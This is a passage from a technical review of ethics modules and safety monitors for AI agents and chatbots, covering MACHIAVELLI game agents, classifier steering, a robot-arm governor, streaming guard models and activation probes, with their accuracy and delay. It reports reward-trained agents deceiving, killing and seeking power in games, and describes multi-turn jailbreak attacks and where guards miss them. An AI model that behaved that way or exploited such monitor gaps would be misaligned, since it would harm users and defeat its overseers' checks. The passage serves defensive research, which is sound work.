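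Hendrycks and colleagues also replaced the classifier with the games' true moral labels. Immorality then fell to 0.13, and the agent completed 3.52% of the game. Adjusting values therefore works well, and the main weakness is the classifier, which was right on only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions. Using the classifier's raw score instead of a threshold made the results worse, because even harmless actions then lost some value at random.

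The classifier reads only the action, not the scene, so it would give "I pull the lever." the same score whether the lever opens a gate or drops someone through a trapdoor. A consequence engine could distinguish the two cases if its simulator included the trapdoor, and a rule engine could if someone had supplied that fact.

The paper gives no running time for the conscience, but it reports that the agent used most of its time and memory to generate candidate actions with the language model. The conscience therefore used less of both than this step did.

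The MACHIAVELLI benchmark (Pan et al., 2023) has 134 text games with more than 572,000 scenes. Its labels cover deception, killing, manipulation and other violations, as well as attempts to gain power. According to *AI Deception* (2023), agents trained only for reward achieved the most goals in these games and behaved unethically most often.

Pan and colleagues also trained agents with an artificial conscience. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) reports that these agents did better than ordinary ones on ten moral measures but worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. This is probably because the training examples did not clearly mark white lies and lies of omission as wrong. A later test on ten of the games found large reductions in deception and trespassing, so the weakness may depend on which games are included. Developers can find a missing rule by reading the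 list of rules, but they may find a classifier's unintended gaps only by testing it.

Some researchers have tried to learn norms from behaviour instead of labels. In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2018) adjust an agent's reward during training when it does something people rarely do, or fails to do something they usually do. In one test, a robot learned to fetch milk without running over babies on the floor, although its original reward did not include a penalty for hitting them. The human data was simulated by a program that followed ethical rules 95% of the time, so the test does not show that the method would work with data from real people. As with other training methods, no separate module checks the finished agent.

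### Steering an agent that is already trained

The conscience in these studies acts on the agent while it learns, so new norms mean new training. Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, leave the trained agent as it is and change only how it selects actions. They trained a separate classifier for each kind of violation and combined its output with the agent's own preferences:

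π(a) = (1 − α) P_RL(a) + α P_attribute(a)

Here P_RL(a) is the probability that the agent alone would choose action *a*, and P_attribute(a) is the probability that the classifiers favour. The weight α runs from 0, where the classifiers have no influence, to 1, where they decide everything. With invented numbers for a scene in which a guard blocks a door, the rule works like this:

| Choice | Agent alone | Classifiers alone | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 |
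|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill the guard | 70% | 5% | 37.5% | 18% |
| Bribe the guard | 20% | 35% | 27.5% | 32% |
| Turn back | 10% | 60% | 35% | 50% |

At α = 0.5, killing the guard is still the most likely choice. The rule takes a weighted average, so it can't block an action unless α is 1 or very close to it. A shield or a rule engine would remove the option of killing the guard.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on ten MACHIAVELLI games. In the table, points are a percentage of the maximum, and an agent that chooses at random scores 100 for violations and for power-seeking:

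| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Same agent, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106 | 103 |
| Same agent, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifiers only (α = 1) | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
| Conscience during training | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |

At α = 0.5, violations fell by 62 points, but the agent lost about four fifths of its lead over random play. The agent trained with a conscience kept most of its game score and committed only slightly more violations. Training therefore balanced score and violations much better in these games, though it has to be repeated for each game.

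Much of the improvement may not come from moral judgement. When the researchers reversed the classifiers to encourage violations, the agent scored 109 for violations at α = 0.4, compared with 102 when the classifiers discouraged them. Both figures are far below the original 162. Mixing in almost any second signal seems to make the agent pursue points less effectively, which in these games also means fewer violations. The classifiers had a clearer effect on the type of violation they targeted. At α = 0.8, deception was 71 when they discouraged it and 159 when they encouraged it.

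Reducing one kind of violation can increase another. Agents steered away from killing and physical harm tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the alternative to violence in the games. Many people would accept that trade, but the method gives every targeted violation equal weight. In a rule engine, the designer could rank the ban on killing above the ban on lying.

The classifiers found 89.6% of true violations on average, but they also raised many false alarms. Stealing is rare in the games, and judging by the reported scores, only about one in 16 of the stealing classifier's warnings was correct. Mujtaba and colleagues consider false alarms less risky than missed violations. That may be reasonable in a game, but a care robot would be of little use if it hesitated over 15 harmless acts for every theft.

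The paper calls the classifiers lightweight and says all the experiments ran on a single graphics processor, but it reports no running times. Each classifier has to judge every available action. With ten classifiers and four choices, that makes 40 judgements per scene, although a graphics processor can handle many at once. The games wait for the player, so the experiments did not test whether the judgements would arrive in time for a system that cannot pause.

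### A "real-time" ethical governor for robot arms

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, apply a moral classifier to robot arms. The governor reads a written description of a task, such as handing someone a pair of scissors. DistilBERT, a small language model that they trained further on everyday moral examples from ETHICS, estimates the probability *p* that the task is unsafe. The governor then computes a risk score:

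R = 0.6 × p + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

Uncertainty is one minus the probability of the likelier verdict, and variance measures how far apart the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe" are. If R is below a threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position. The paper does not give the threshold. With the standard formula for variance, the score works out as follows:

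| Probability unsafe | 0.6 × p | 0.2 × uncertainty | 0.2 × variance | Risk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.060 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.112 |
| 0.5 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.540 | 0.020 | 0.032 | 0.592 |

The last two terms partly cancel, because variance is lowest when uncertainty is highest. With only two possible verdicts, all three terms depend only on *p*, and their total always rises with it. Any threshold on the risk score therefore gives the same decisions as some threshold on *p* alone. "Neuro-symbolic" means a combination of neural networks and explicit reasoning, but this threshold is the only explicit rule in the published algorithm, which contains no obligations or exceptions that an inspector could read.

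The classifier was right in 72–73% of cases. It wrongly flagged about 22% of acceptable examples (324) and missed about 33% of unacceptable ones (419). Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut describe the governor as a conservative filter, but such a filter would normally miss fewer unacceptable examples in exchange for more false alarms.

The training results also suggest the probabilities are unreliable. The model's error on its training examples fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05, while its error on new examples rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75. This is a typical sign of *overfitting*, in which a model memorises its examples instead of learning a general pattern. The error measure penalises confident mistakes most heavily, so the model had probably become more certain of its wrong answers. A risk score built on those probabilities would be misleading in exactly the cases where the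 governor is needed.

The paper gives no delay measurements for the classifier or the whole system. It refers to "low-latency" control because the classifier runs on a graphics processor, and its tests used written descriptions and simulated tasks instead of a physical arm. A model as small as DistilBERT may well be fast enough, but the paper doesn't demonstrate its claim that the governor works in real time.

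*VLA-Corrector* (2026) reports the delay added by a learned monitor, though the monitor is not an ethics module. It runs while a robot arm carries out its current action. The arm performs ten actions a second, which leaves 100 ms for each computation, and the computation took 27.57 ms at the 95th percentile. The monitor made the arm wait 0.008 ms longer on average, and none of the 500 measured steps missed its deadline.

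The ethical governor may not need to be that fast, because it evaluates a whole task and could do so once, before the arm starts to move. A half-second delay would then hardly matter. But if a child reaches for the scissors halfway through, the task description stays the same, so the governor would have no new input that could change its result. An explicit rule that stops the arm when a hand comes too close would cover this case if the sensors detect the hand in time.

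## Checking a language model's text while it is being written

Unlike a robot's task description, which is complete before the arm moves, a chatbot's answer grows token by token while the user reads it. The ethics module for a chatbot is usually a *guard model*, a second neural network that classifies text as safe or unsafe. The operator has to decide how often to run the guard on an unfinished answer. Frequent checks can catch harmful text earlier, but they need more computation, and the guard has to classify fragments whose meaning may still change.

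### Once, at every token or at every sentence

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this choice as a *schedule*, a list of the points in an answer at which the guard runs. For an answer of *T* tokens, a guard that checks only the finished text has the schedule (*T*), and one that checks every token has the schedule (1, 2, …, *T*). The guard can also run at the end of each sentence. At every scheduled point, it reads the question and everything written so far, estimates the probability that the text is unsafe, and blocks the answer if that probability reaches a threshold.

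A single check at the end gives the guard the full context, but the user either waits for the whole answer or reads it before the verdict. The chatbot also finishes writing harmful answers that the service will discard. Checking every token allows the earliest intervention, but many fragments are misleading. For example, "Next, you need to kill" sounds alarming until "the frozen program" follows. Checking after each sentence usually gives the guard enough meaning to judge, and the user waits only for the sentence to end.

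The average answer in Yu and colleagues' delay estimate has 160 tokens in 16 chunks, so the guard is called once if it checks only at the end, 16 times if it checks at every chunk, and 160 times if it checks at every token. If the guard rereads the answer from the beginning each time, it processes 160 tokens with one check at the end, 1,360 with a check at every chunk, and 12,880 with a check at every token.

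These chunks are shorter than most sentences because the program that splits the text also treats commas as boundaries. It has no special handling for decimals, web addresses or computer code, so it can split "3.5" into two chunks.

### Keeping one chunk ahead of the reader

SentGuard, the guard that Yu and colleagues built, is a language model with four billion parameters (4B), the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. It runs alongside the chatbot:

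1. The chatbot writes into a buffer that the user cannot see.
2. When a chunk ends, SentGuard starts to check the question and the answer so far. The chatbot carries on with the next chunk.
3. If the verdict is "safe", the service shows the user the chunk that SentGuard has just checked.
4. If the verdict is "unsafe", the service stops the chatbot and discards the unchecked text. It can then show a refusal, or have the chatbot continue with general safety information only.

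Suppose a chatbot writes 160 tokens a second in ten-token chunks, each taking 62.5 ms. A user asks how to get into a laptop, and the third chunk of the answer explains how to break into someone else's. SentGuard takes 36 ms per check on average. The first chunk is complete at 62.5 ms and appears on the screen at 98.5 ms, while the chatbot is still writing the second. The third is complete at 187.5 ms, and SentGuard returns an "unsafe" verdict at 223.5 ms. By then the chatbot has written almost six tokens of the fourth chunk, which the service throws away. The user has seen only the first two chunks.

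The buffer hides each chunk from the user until it has been checked. But if two chunks pass because they look harmless and later turn out to be the start of a dangerous recipe, the user has already seen them.

SentGuard writes its verdict first and then its evidence, which includes a risk level and the type of harm, so the service can act before SentGuard finishes. The 36 ms probably covers only the verdict, because a model of this size is unlikely to write the full evidence that quickly.

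### When the check is fast enough to hide

A check stays hidden if it finishes before the chatbot completes the next chunk. With *n* tokens per chunk, *v* tokens a second and a check that takes *D* seconds, the condition is

D ≤ n/v, or equivalently v ≤ n/D.

For ten-token chunks and a 36 ms check, the limit is 10/0.036, or about 278 tokens a second. At 160 tokens a second, the check finishes 26.5 ms before the next chunk does. The final check always adds its full 36 ms because the chatbot has nothing left to write. For an answer of *M* chunks, the total added delay is

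(M − 1) × max(0, D − n/v) + D.

If the chatbot instead pauses for each of the 16 checks, they add 16 × 36 = 576 ms. In parallel, they add only 36 ms at speeds from 20 to 160 tokens a second. At 320 tokens a second, a chunk takes 31.25 ms, so each of the first 15 checks falls 4.75 ms short and the total comes to 107 ms. (Yu and colleagues report 102.5 ms, which matches 14 such waits instead of 15.)

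These totals measure when the answer is complete. The first words also appear later than they would without a guard, because the user has to wait for the first chunk and its check. The table applies the same averages to both delays:

| Writing speed | Delay to first words, chunk checks | Delay to first words, one check at end | Delay to complete answer, parallel chunk checks | Delay to complete answer, chatbot pauses for each check |
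|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens/s | 486 ms | 7,986 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| 160 tokens/s | 92 ms | 1,030 ms | 36 ms | 576 ms |
| 320 tokens/s | 64 ms | 533 ms | 107 ms | 576 ms |

When a chatbot generates text slowly, most of the delay before the first words appear comes from waiting for enough text to check. Checking a shorter first chunk would reduce this delay, but a faster guard would make little difference.

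Yu and colleagues estimated the added delay by replaying stored answers at assumed speeds, using the average time per check. They did not measure it in a live service, where checks may have to queue or share a processor with the chatbot. They also don't state what hardware they used to get the 36 ms figure. Averages also hide the effect of short chunks. In a list of single words separated by commas, a chunk may have only two tokens, which take 12.5 ms to write at 160 tokens a second. After several such chunks in a row, the checks would lag behind the text until a longer chunk let them catch up.

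An operator with a slower guard can use longer chunks. At 100 tokens a second, a 200 ms check needs chunks of at least 20 tokens, and the first words then appear almost 400 ms later than without a guard.

### Recognising harm in an unfinished answer

Yu and colleagues tested SentGuard on five collections of safe and unsafe answers. On average across the collections, it flagged 90.5% of the unsafe answers within their first two chunks and wrongly flagged 7.41% of the safe ones at some point. The false alarm rate ranged from about 4.5% to 15.2% depending on the collection. It may be lower in ordinary conversation, because many of the safe answers respond to provocative questions.

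The same tests included GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model instructed to act as a guard, and guards designed for complete texts. They included two versions of Qwen3Guard, a family of guards from the Chinese company Alibaba, one that judges complete texts and one that judges every token.

| Guard | Unsafe answers flagged within two chunks | Safe answers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | 90.5% | 7.4% |
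| Qwen3Guard, complete texts (8B) | 77.9% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3Guard, every token (8B) | 69.6% | 9.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.3% | 17.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 58.1% | 11.5% |

One of the five collections is Yu and colleagues' own, and SentGuard was trained on similar examples. But SentGuard also came first on the other four by this measure, even though it is smaller than the other specialised guards in the table. Training it on partial answers as well as complete ones raised the share of unsafe answers it flagged within two chunks from 61.3% to 88.7% on a collection called WildGuardTest.

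The 90.5% figure counts chunks from the start of the answer, not from the point where the answer becomes harmful. On one collection, SentGuard flagged 96.4% of unsafe answers after a single chunk. It may have relied partly on the question, which it also reads, although it is instructed to judge only the answer. Relying on the question would still stop harmful answers, but it would make SentGuard less useful when a harmless question leads to a harmful answer.

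Stopping unsafe answers early also saves computation. On average, it saved between 64 and 451 tokens per unsafe answer, depending on the collection, which is far more than the few tokens the chatbot writes during the last check.

### A verdict on every token

The streaming version of Qwen3Guard avoids rereading the answer. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe how they added small classifiers, called *heads*, to the last layer of a language model. As the guard reads each token, this layer produces a list of numbers, *h*, that represents the text so far. One head turns *h* into a verdict on the answer:

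x = LayerNorm(W₁h), p = softmax(W₂x)

W₁ and W₂ are learned tables of weights, LayerNorm rescales the numbers, and softmax turns the result into probabilities for "safe", "controversial" and "unsafe". A separate head judges the user's question. The guard stores its earlier calculations, so it can check each new token in one more step without rereading the earlier text. It needs only the chatbot's text, unlike a probe, which reads the chatbot's internal activations.

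Training such a guard requires a label for every token, but people find it hard to agree on the exact word at which an answer becomes harmful. Zhao and colleagues therefore generated the labels automatically. They cut an unsafe answer off after each token and had several language models continue it. A token became a candidate if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial. A large language model then judged only the text up to that point. The first token to pass both tests marked the start of the harmful part, and every token after it received the same label.

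The second test is necessary because a harmful question can make most continuations harmful even when the answer so far is only "The". To reduce false alarms further, the guard flags an answer only after two suspicious tokens in a row.

To measure detection delay, annotators marked the first unsafe sentence in 813 answers. In almost 86% of them, the guard's first flag fell within that sentence. It did worse on 569 examples that included the chatbot's reasoning before the answer, where it detected unsafe content within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. A chatbot writing 100 tokens a second produces 128 tokens in 1.3 seconds. Reasoning is harder to judge because it is often long and disorganised.

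The streaming version scores about two points lower than the complete-text version on *F1*, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines the share of warnings that are correct with the share of harmful texts caught. But its computing time grows almost in proportion to the length of the answer, while the complete-text version's time rose much more steeply when Zhao and colleagues made it reread the growing answer every 32 tokens. They report only relative times, not milliseconds.

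A chatbot can continue the conversation after its text is flagged. Zhao and colleagues also connected the guard to CARE, a system that holds back 40 tokens, discards them if the guard flags them, and steers the chatbot towards a safer continuation, with up to five attempts. With a small chatbot and prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, the share of safe answers rose from 47.5% to 85.7%, as judged by a larger model. Users would have waited for an average of 70 extra tokens, or 0.7 seconds at 100 tokens a second. The wait would be shorter in ordinary use, where the guard should flag text less often.

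### Predicting where an answer is heading

Qwen3Guard's token labels mark where an answer has already become harmful. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, instead train a guard called StreamGuard to predict whether harm is likely to follow. Its target is the expected harmfulness of the finished answer, given the question *x* and the first *t* tokens of the answer:

V(x, y₁…yₜ) = E[harm(x, y₁…yₜ + continuation)]

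Here *E* is the average over possible continuations, and *harm* is a score from 0 to 1. Kavumba and colleagues estimate this average by having four language models write four continuations each and scoring the results with Qwen3Guard. If 12 of the 16 continuations score 1 and the rest 0, the target for that point is 0.75. They do this before deployment. In a running service, StreamGuard scores the text without generating any continuations.

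StreamGuard can flag a sentence that begins "To open the lock without the owner noticing, first" before it contains any instructions, because many of its likely continuations do. It would give the word "First" alone a low score if most continuations were harmless, even if one particular answer later became dangerous.

Kavumba and colleagues tested StreamGuard on the 813 answers that Zhao and colleagues had annotated. They counted a flag as on time if it came by the end of the first unsafe sentence:

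| Guard (8B) | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, every token | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

All 813 answers are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything at the first token would score 100%. A separate test on harmless answers with suspicious wording shows that StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard do not flag everything. StreamGuard wrongly flagged 4.5% of these answers and Qwen3Guard 4.6%.

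Designers can still catch unsafe answers sooner by accepting more false alarms. When Kavumba and colleagues trained StreamGuard on the most harmful continuation instead of the average, it flagged 95.1% of the unsafe answers on time, but the false alarm rate on harmless answers rose to 6.8%.

The test provides little evidence about long-range prediction. In 91% of the examples, the first unsafe sentence is the first sentence of the answer, so there is almost no earlier text to predict it from. A flag at the end of the unsafe sentence also counts as on time, even though a user reading unbuffered output has read the whole sentence by then.

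StreamGuard can run in parallel with a chatbot and, on average, finish checking each token before the next one reaches the user. On Nvidia H100 graphics processors, with at least 1,024 tokens already read, the 8B version took an average of 9.5 ms per token. An 8B chatbot took 9.8 ms to write each token, and a 70B chatbot took 99.2 ms. But in these tests StreamGuard waits for two suspicious tokens in a row, so without a buffer both may already be on the screen.

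When the guard runs alongside the 8B chatbot, it is busy 97% of the time, which leaves almost no spare time for slow cases. It also uses nearly as much processor time as the chatbot, so avoiding a delay this way almost doubles the total. The 70B chatbot ran on two processors, and the same guard adds only about 5% to its processor time. A 1B version of StreamGuard takes 3.2 ms per token and was on time slightly more often, in 92.9% of cases, although it missed 5.5% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless ones. The 1B version may be the better choice for a small chatbot.

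### Why measured delays range from 4 ms to 1.4 seconds

Most guards judge a complete prompt or answer, and their published delays differ widely. *Protect* (Avinash, Pareek and Hada, 2025) describes a guard from the company FutureAGI that checks text, images and sound for toxicity, sexism, privacy violations and attempts to override a chatbot's instructions. *DeepContext* (Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Highflame, compares ten guards on conversations with several turns. *An Introduction to Real-Time Guardrails using Qwen3Guard* (Arora, 2025) reports an independent test of the version of Qwen3Guard that judges complete text, run on a commercial hosting service.

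| Guard | Delay | Processor | What the time covers | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 4 ms, mean | A100 | One conversation turn | Albrethsen and colleagues |
| WildGuard (7B) | 22 ms, median | H100 | Writing at most two tokens | Avinash and colleagues |
| Protect | 26 ms, median | H100 | Writing at most two tokens | Avinash and colleagues |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 28 ms, median | H100 | Writing at most two tokens | Avinash and colleagues |
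| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 43 ms, mean | A100 | One conversation turn | Albrethsen and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard (8B) | 64 ms, mean | A100 | One conversation turn | Albrethsen and colleagues |
| Protect | 65 ms, median | Not stated | Complete verdict on a text | Avinash and colleagues |
| Protect | 653 ms, median | Not stated | Verdict and explanation | Avinash and colleagues |
| Qwen3Guard (0.6B) | 1,020 ms, mean | A10G | Request to a hosted service, 210 words | Arora |
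| Qwen3Guard (4B) | 1,420 ms, mean | A100 | Request to a hosted service, 210 words | Arora |

Qwen3Guard took 64 ms in one test and over a second in another, although the slower test used much smaller models. In the slower test, Arora sent requests to a hosting service and measured the full time from request to reply. The 4B model is almost seven times as large as the 0.6B one but took only 0.24 to 0.37 seconds longer. The more powerful A100 GPU was no faster than the A10G, according to Arora because a single request cannot use the A100's extra capacity. These results also suggest that much of the delay came from the network and the hosting software rather than the guard's own calculations.

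Arora's figures apply to a service that is already running; a cold start took 19 to 39 seconds. Arora concludes that a guard is rarely worth an extra second when modern chatbots already have safety training. That is reasonable for this setup, but the faster measurements weaken it as a general argument against guards.

Many guards are language models that write their verdicts token by token, so their delay also depends on how much they write. Protect took 26 ms when limited to two tokens, 65 ms to write its complete label, and 653 ms to add an explanation. Avinash and colleagues place the label first, so a service can act on it after 65 ms and store the explanation for auditors later. Output length may also explain why Llama Guard 4 was faster than the smaller Qwen3Guard in Albrethsen and colleagues' test, since Qwen3Guard writes at least two lines for each verdict.

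A guard has to read its instructions, the policy and the conversation before it can write anything. Avinash and colleagues attribute most of the differences between the guards in their two-token test to the length of these instructions. The main part of their paper does not give the length of the texts they tested, so an operator cannot tell how the figures would change for a long document. Protect has a separately trained add-on for each of its four types of violation, so a service that needs all four may have to run the guard four times, in parallel or one after another.

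DeepContext, Highflame's own guard, condenses each turn into a list of numbers and uses it to update a running summary instead of rereading the conversation. Qwen3Guard's streaming version similarly keeps its earlier calculations from token to token. DeepContext took 19 ms per turn on both an A100 and a much weaker T4, and 474 ms on a computer without a graphics processor. Cloud services took between 77 ms (Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield) and 235 ms (Amazon's guard), including network time.

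Albrethsen and colleagues list the delay for IBM's Granite Guardian as 125 ms in their table but 1,430 ms in their discussion, without explaining the difference. A delay of 1,430 ms would make the guard useless for live chat, while many services could accept 125 ms.

In the same comparison, slower guards were not more accurate. The test included 210 conversations in which an attacker gradually led a chatbot towards a harmful answer. Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught 60% of them in 4 ms per turn, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% in 43 ms, and Amazon's guard caught 40% in 235 ms. DeepContext caught 83%, but its developers chose the test and had trained DeepContext on other examples from some of the same collections.

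The delay in the slowest cases also depends on the setup. In the two-token test, the 99th-percentile delay was 51 ms for WildGuard, 61 ms for Llama Guard 4 and 70 ms for Protect, each more than twice the guard's median. Operators therefore need to test a guard with their service's own texts, processors and traffic to know whether it is fast enough.

### Checking the prompt while the answer is under way

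A service can send the user's prompt to the guard and the chatbot at the same time, as Zhao and colleagues propose for Qwen3Guard's streaming version. If the guard flags the prompt, the service interrupts the chatbot. This avoids some or all of the delay from the check, but wastes the computation the chatbot has already spent on a blocked prompt.

The amount of wasted computation depends on the guard's speed. The hypothetical chatbot from earlier produces its first token after 500 ms and another every 10 ms, for an answer of 300 tokens. A 64 ms guard finishes while the chatbot is still processing the prompt, so it adds no delay for the user, and a blocked prompt wastes at most 64 ms of processing.

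If a guard takes 1,420 ms to check a prompt, the chatbot has already written 93 tokens by the time the check ends. The service has to hold these tokens back until then, so a user whose prompt passes sees the first words after 1,420 ms. This is still half a second earlier than if the chatbot had waited for the guard before writing. If the guard blocks 20 of 1,000 prompts, the service discards 1,860 tokens, which is only 0.6% of the 294,000 that the chatbot writes for the other 980 users.

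If the guard blocks half of the 1,000 prompts during an attack, the chatbot writes 46,500 useless tokens, equal to 31% of the 150,000 that reach users. On busy servers, this extra work could slow everyone's answers. The operator could switch to checking prompts first whenever the share of blocked prompts rises above a set level.

Prompt checks also produce more disputed verdicts than checks on answers. Zhao and colleagues found that borderline questions are labeled acceptable in some collections of test prompts, because the chatbot may answer them safely, and unsafe in others. On a strict collection called Aegis, the 8B complete-text version of Qwen3Guard scored an F1 of 91.4 when it treated controversial prompts as unsafe and 76.0 when it treated them as safe. On a more permissive collection from OpenAI, the scores were 68.8 and 81.3. The Qwen3Guard report's headline averages use the better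 setting for each collection, and Arora objects that an operator has to choose one setting for all prompts. A service that also checks the answer can choose the lenient setting for prompts, because a borderline question leads to harm only if the answer is harmful.

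## Reading a model's internal activations and escalating doubtful cases

A separate guard has to reprocess text that the chatbot has already read or written. A probe avoids most of this repetition because it is a small classifier that uses the numbers the chatbot computes internally as its input. A simple probe needs so little computation that an operator can run it on every token of every conversation and send only the doubtful cases to a slower, more accurate classifier.

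### A weighted sum of activations

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, called *activations*, which represent the token in the context of the text so far. A *linear probe* multiplies every activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

z = w·ψ + b, p = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Here ψ is the list of activations at the current token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, z is the score, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Suppose a tiny model had three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 1.5, 0.5 and −2, with b = −1. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 1 = 0.5, which gives a probability of 62%.

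*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads all the layers of a model at once. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe does one multiplication and one addition per activation, or about 377,000 operations per token (2 × 46 × 4,096). A small separate guard model with four billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is about 21,000 times as many. If the monitored model had twice as many layers, the guard model would still need over 10,000 times as many operations as the probe.

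These counts cover only the calculation of the score. They leave out the work of getting the activations to the probe and the result back to the rest of the system, which matters more.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished text

Training examples usually have a single label for the whole exchange, both the user's question and the chatbot's answer. But a streaming probe has to give a verdict at every token, and a harmful answer often begins harmlessly. Cunningham and colleagues changed the usual training method in two ways to deal with this.

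They first smooth the scores by averaging them over the last 16 tokens. Suppose one harmless token scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it each score −2. On its own, that token would have a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average score is −1.375, which corresponds to 20%, so the answer continues. In a running service they use a moving average that gives older scores less and less weight, because it requires storing only one number per conversation instead of 16.

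Smoothing slightly delays detection. If every token in a passage scores 8, the 16-token average rises above zero only at the passage's fourth token.

The second change concerns the *loss*, the measure of error that training reduces. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to become harmful. An ordinary loss compares the prediction at every token with the label of the whole exchange, so it pushes the probe towards a probability of 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each position by how confidently the probe predicts harm there:

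weight at token t = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / (sum of exp(z̄ₛ/τ) over all positions s)

Here z̄ₜ is the smoothed score, and τ, which the paper sets to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. If three positions have scores of −4, 0 and 3, their weights are 0.1%, 4.7% and 95.2%. The probe can therefore rate the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, nearly the whole penalty falls on the most suspicious passage, where a false alarm would cut the answer off.

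Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *ADTGuard* how much the training labels matter. ADTGuard is a larger add-on that also reads a model's activations. When they trained it with every token of a harmful answer labelled "harmful", it wrongly flagged 137 of 467 safe answers at some point and missed 10 of 533 unsafe ones. When they gradually used the guard's own predictions from earlier training rounds to locate where the harm begins, false alarms fell to 38, but missed unsafe answers rose to 31.

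Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 stored exchanges in which people tried to get dangerous information out of a chatbot. Smoothing and weighting each reduced the share of successful attempts, and the two together worked best. About 1.4% of attempts succeeded when the probe used all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, and more succeeded when it used fewer. At the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations, the probe outperformed a small separate classifier and almost matched a larger one, which Anthropic had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

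Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than averaging the two separate classifiers, apparently because a probe and a classifier make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for these averages using the test examples, which may have inflated the results, though equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the larger classifier.

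### Measured delay and computing cost

Developers have timed three activation-reading guards that are more complex than a linear probe. *Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an add-on with 20 million parameters that updates a running memory of the risk at each token. ADTGuard has about 16 million parameters and chooses which four layers to read at each token. *PGuard* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents several versions of a guard from Alibaba, some with a memory and one without.

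| Guard | Test conditions | Added time per token | Added time to first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kelp | 8B model, no serving software | 0.42 ms (1.9%) | 1.3 ms (1%) |
| ADTGuard | 8B model, one request at a time | 2.33 ms (12%) | 23.6 ms (23%) |
| PGuard | 9B model in SGLang, eight requests at a time | 1.3–1.8% | 0–3.6% |

The Kelp and ADTGuard figures are for prompts of 1,000 tokens and answers of 1,024 tokens, and their times per token are averages over the whole request. Li and colleagues give Kelp's delay as less than 0.5 ms per token, but they measured 0.60 ms for answers of 512 tokens. Compared with the result for 1,024 tokens, this would mean that Kelp delayed the second 512 tokens by only 0.23 ms each. Since Kelp does the same work for every token, the difference probably comes from variation between runs. Either delay would be hard to notice in a chat.

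The measured delays are much larger than the operation counts would suggest. By the rule of two operations per parameter, Kelp needs 40 million operations per token, or 0.25% of the 16 billion that an 8B chatbot needs, yet it added 1.9% to the total time. ADTGuard reads several layers, so it uses some of its parameters several times per token. Even if it used all of them five times, it would need only about 1% of the chatbot's operations, but it added 12% to the time.

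Much of the extra time comes from coordination. A graphics processor has to start each calculation separately and fetch its data from memory, which can take longer than a small calculation itself. The guard also has to send its scores to the computer's main processor. If the main processor waits for a score before it sends the next piece of work, the graphics processor sits idle, which delays every conversation in the same batch.

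Lin and colleagues measured these sources of delay by removing them one at a time. In one version of PGuard, the chatbot produced 2.9–4.1% fewer tokens per second than without a guard. When the system sent the scores to the main processor in the background, the loss fell to 1.2–1.8%, although the guard still did the same calculations. In another version, merging 18 small matrix multiplications into two reduced the loss by 1.0–1.4 percentage points.

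PGuard can also score the text once every ten tokens, which takes a tenth of the work of scoring at every token. But the model may generate up to nine more tokens after a harmful one before PGuard scores it, a delay of up to 90 ms at 100 tokens a second.

Wei and colleagues tested ADTGuard without most such optimisations. In particular, they did not let the guard's work overlap with the chatbot's. A well-tuned service could probably reduce the 12%.

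ADTGuard's longer delay before the first token probably comes instead from holding back each token until the guard has checked it. The guard needs the activations that the chatbot computes when it reads a token, and the chatbot reads each token only when it starts on the next one, so the output runs one step behind. The user waits for this extra step once, at the start of the answer. In this test, a step with the guard took about 21 ms, which accounts for most of the 23.6 ms added delay. The added delay also changed little with prompt length, from 21.6 ms for 128 tokens to 25.5 ms for 2,048. Kelp's 1.3 ms is too short to include such a step, so Li and colleagues cannot have held back the first token in this way.

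### Cost on busy servers

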